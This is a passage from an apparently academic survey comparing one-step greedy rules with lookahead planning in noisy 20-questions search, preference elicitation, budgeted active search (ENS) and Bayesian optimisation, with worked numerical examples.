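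The earlier example of two medical tests breaks the second condition. After a positive result, the common illness has a probability of 99%, and the doctor has no question that splits the remaining probability evenly. The gain of the next question then depends on the earlier answer, so planning ahead can help. The condition on errors also excludes many realistic searches. Jedynak and colleagues point out that in a search for the point where a curve crosses zero, measurements are usually less reliable near that point.

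The choice of entropy as the objective matters because policies that lower it equally can differ in how accurately they locate a point. Suppose the point is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and either answer is wrong 10% of the time. One optimal policy always asks whether the point lies to the left of the median of the current belief. Another asks a fixed list of questions, one for each binary digit of the position in order. Both lower the entropy by 10.6 bits in 20 questions. But the second policy never checks the first digit again, so there is a 10% chance that it puts the point in the wrong half. The first policy keeps rechecking doubtful places, so it is better for anyone who needs an accurate position.

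In two dimensions, a policy can also lower the entropy by learning one coordinate very precisely and nothing about the other. Jedynak and colleagues therefore study a second objective that requires low entropy for both coordinates. For this objective they prove only that a simple policy becomes optimal as the number of questions grows.

The exact result extends to some related problems but not to others. *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization* shows that when several people with different error rates answer, the best policy for asking them one after another performs exactly as well as the best policy for asking them together. In *Probabilistic Group Testing under Sum Observations* (2014), a questioner looks for several objects at once and learns how many lie in a region. The guarantee there is a factor of two, even with error-free answers. Greedy selection lowers the entropy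 more than a fixed list of questions, but the list is easier to use.

### Preference questions with freely designed options

Pallone and colleagues extended the argument to preferences. A user's weights on an item's features are unknown, and in each question the user picks a favourite from a few options. Each option is the best for one region of possible weights, so the user's choice is a noisy indication of which region contains the true weights. The same formula gives the information gain. If the questioner can always design options whose regions have the probabilities that maximize this gain, greedy selection by information gain is optimal for any number of questions.

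With two options and errors that are equally likely in either direction, the best split is even, and a questioner who can design any pair can always achieve it. Other kinds of error may require a split that no pair provides. For example, if the weights have a normal distribution centred on zero, the flat boundary of any comparison cuts the distribution exactly in half, so a required split of two to one is impossible. For two options, Pallone and colleagues prove that the required split exists if and only if its larger part is no greater than the largest share of probability that such a boundary can leave on one side. For three or more options, they prove nearly the same condition.

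In practice the list of options is usually fixed, so the exact theorem no longer applies. But no policy can gain more than *C* per question on average, so *C* still limits how much planning could add. With a 10% error rate, an even split gains 0.531 bits, which is the ceiling, and a 60-to-40 split gains 0.512. If every question in a greedy run splits the probability at least as evenly as 60 to 40, the run gains at least 96.5% of the information that any policy could gain from the same number of questions, however far ahead it plans. The guarantee weakens if only less even splits remain. For example, an 80-to-20 split gains only 0.358 bits, or 67% of the ceiling.

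The model of errors is a more serious limitation. It assumes that a user is equally likely to pick the option they truly prefer whether they prefer it slightly or strongly. The proof doesn't cover the Bradley-Terry model, in which near-ties produce more errors, so two questions with the same split can provide very different amounts of information.

Pallone and colleagues also compared greedy selection by information gain with a rule that chooses the question expected to most reduce the rate of wrong predictions after one answer. The two performed similarly on both measures in various simulated settings, and information gain took far less computation. Both are one-step rules, so the comparison doesn't show whether deeper planning would have reduced wrong predictions further.

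### Searching with a limited budget

Looking ahead has a clear purpose in active search. For example, a chemist with a limited number of tests wants to find as many active compounds as possible. Each test may find an active compound, and it also provides information about similar ones. A one-step rule always tests the compound most likely to be active, without considering how much the result would help in choosing later tests.

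Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2017) proved in *Efficient Nonmyopic Active Search* that no polynomial-time policy can guarantee a constant fraction of the best result for every such problem. They also proposed a practical method, efficient nonmyopic search (ENS), that accounts for the whole remaining budget. ENS scores each candidate compound as if the chemist would test it, learn the result, and then spend the rest of the budget on one simultaneous batch. With *T* tests left, this score is the compound's probability of being active plus the expected sum of the *T* − 1 highest remaining probabilities after the result.

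The assumption of a single batch removes the branching that makes exact planning require so much computation. The best batch is the compounds most likely to be active, because the expected number of active compounds in a batch is the sum of its compounds' probabilities of being active, even when the results depend on one another.

For example, suppose there are many unrelated compounds, each with a 30% chance of being active. There is also a family of 20 similar compounds, with a 20% chance that all are active and an 80% chance that all are inactive. A member of the family is less likely to be active than an unrelated compound, but testing one member shows whether all 20 are active. The table shows the scores.

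| Tests left | Unrelated compound | Member of the family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 4.16 |

With ten tests, the one-step rule never tries the family and finds three active compounds on average, while ENS finds 4.16. With one test left, the two rules choose the same test. More generally, *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (2018) describes how the reward for exploring under ENS falls as the budget runs down, as it does under the optimal policy.

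*Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search* (2021) notes that ENS makes the optimal choice if the remaining results are independent of one another after the next result. In the example, this holds after a test of a family member, but not after a test of an unrelated compound, because the family's results still depend on one another. With ten tests left, testing an unrelated compound first is worth 4.02, since the chemist can try the family next, but ENS calculates 3.00 because it assumes the remaining tests are chosen as a batch, before any of their results are known. If there were a second family of the same kind, ENS would also undervalue a test of the first. The true value would be 4.98, since the chemist could try the second family if the first turned out to be inactive, but ENS would still calculate 4.16. ENS makes the right first choice in both cases despite these errors.

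ENS can also miss the benefit of planning ahead entirely. Suppose two tests together reveal where the active compounds are, but either test alone leaves all the probabilities unchanged. ENS then assigns no value to the information from the first test, because it considers how only one result would change later choices. It can search two or more steps exactly before treating the remaining tests as a batch, but this takes much more computation and would still miss the benefit if a longer sequence of tests were needed.

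In experiments, ENS found significantly more active items than one-step and other short-sighted methods with the same budget. Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018) extended the comparison to tests run in batches in *Efficient Nonmyopic Batch Active Search*. Methods that considered the remaining budget usually did significantly better there too, and a varied batch was important.

Planning takes a lot of computation, even with the batch assumption. For 100,000 compounds, a direct calculation would update the probabilities of all the other compounds for each of two possible results per candidate, or about 20 billion updates for a single choice. If each result affects only a compound's nearest neighbours, a faster version takes on the order of *n*(log *n* + *m* log *m* + *T*) steps, where *n* is the number of compounds, *m* is the largest number of neighbours, and *T* is the number of tests left.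 With 100 neighbours and 500 tests left, that is on the order of 100 million steps. *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning* (2024) describes even this as too slow for very large collections or real-time recommendations, and trains a policy in advance to imitate ENS.

### Planning in Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding the best setting of an expensive process, such as a recipe or a machine, in as few trials as possible. A common one-step rule, expected improvement, scores a trial by how much it is expected to beat the best result so far. Like the chemist's one-step rule, it leaves out any benefit the result may have for later trials.

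Planning is harder here because both the settings and the results vary continuously, so a program can't list all the paths. *Efficient Nonmyopic Bayesian Optimization via One-Shot Multi-Step Trees* (Jiang, Karrer and colleagues, 2020) uses a tree of simulated results. The program draws a few possible results of the first trial, picks a second trial for each, draws results for those trials, and continues to the chosen depth. With ten simulated results at each stage, a plan of four trials contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 settings. The program adjusts all of them together, instead of solving the later stages again for every possible first trial.

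The method was the first to make multi-step expected improvement practical in a general form, and it outperformed existing methods on a wide range of test problems. But the tree still grows exponentially with depth. A fifth trial in the example would add 10,000 settings, so the method makes it feasible to plan a few steps ahead but not many.

In the preference version of the task, a person can't rate a setting with a number and can only say which of two settings they prefer. After such an answer, the program's belief about the settings' values doesn't follow a simple normal distribution, so planning even one step ahead is difficult to calculate. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (Wu and Gardner, 2026) derives an exact formula for the knowledge gradient, a well-known rule that scores a comparison by how much the answer is expected to raise the estimated value of the setting the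 program would then recommend.

Researchers had previously considered this calculation intractable. The exact rule often did better than existing ones on a set of test problems, but Wu and Gardner also present a case that shows its limitations. The knowledge gradient is still a one-step rule, because it considers how a single answer affects the final recommendation. Their results show that choosing the one-step score well and calculating it well can clearly improve performance without planning further ahead.

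### How much is left to gain

When an objective has diminishing returns, planning a few steps ahead hardly improves the worst-case guarantee. Suppose a method repeatedly adds the best pair of sensors. By the argument from 1978, each pair closes at least 2/*k* of the remaining gap to the best set of *k* sensors. For ten sensors, choosing pairs instead of single sensors raises the guarantee from 65% to 67% of the best value, and both figures approach 63% as the number of sensors grows. A search of any fixed depth takes polynomial time, so unless P = NP, it can't guarantee more than 63% for all adaptive submodular problems.

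Planning ahead can still help with particular problems. In the six-room corridor, the best pair of sensors covers one more room than the greedy pair, but its first sensor covers only three rooms, while the first greedy choice covers four. If work stops after one sensor, planning ahead leaves one fewer room covered. It is therefore better suited to problems where the number of selections is known in advance than to those where selection may stop at any time.

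Planning several questions ahead also relies more heavily on the model of the answers. A one-step rule needs the probabilities of the next answer, while a four-step rule needs the probabilities of sequences of answers. If the model puts the probability of each answer 10% too high along some path, it overestimates the probability of four such answers by 46%, which can make a plan that depends on a rare sequence look much better than it is.

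Before building a planner, one can quickly check how much it could help by running the greedy rule in simulation and comparing the result with a limit that no policy can beat. For the ring of outcomes, the greedy rule stops at 0.75 although a user's favourite pair is worth 0.95, so a deeper search is clearly worth trying. But on Al-Thani and colleagues' data about toxic chemicals, greedy selection came so close to the lower limit that perfect planning could have saved at most about one question in 3,000.
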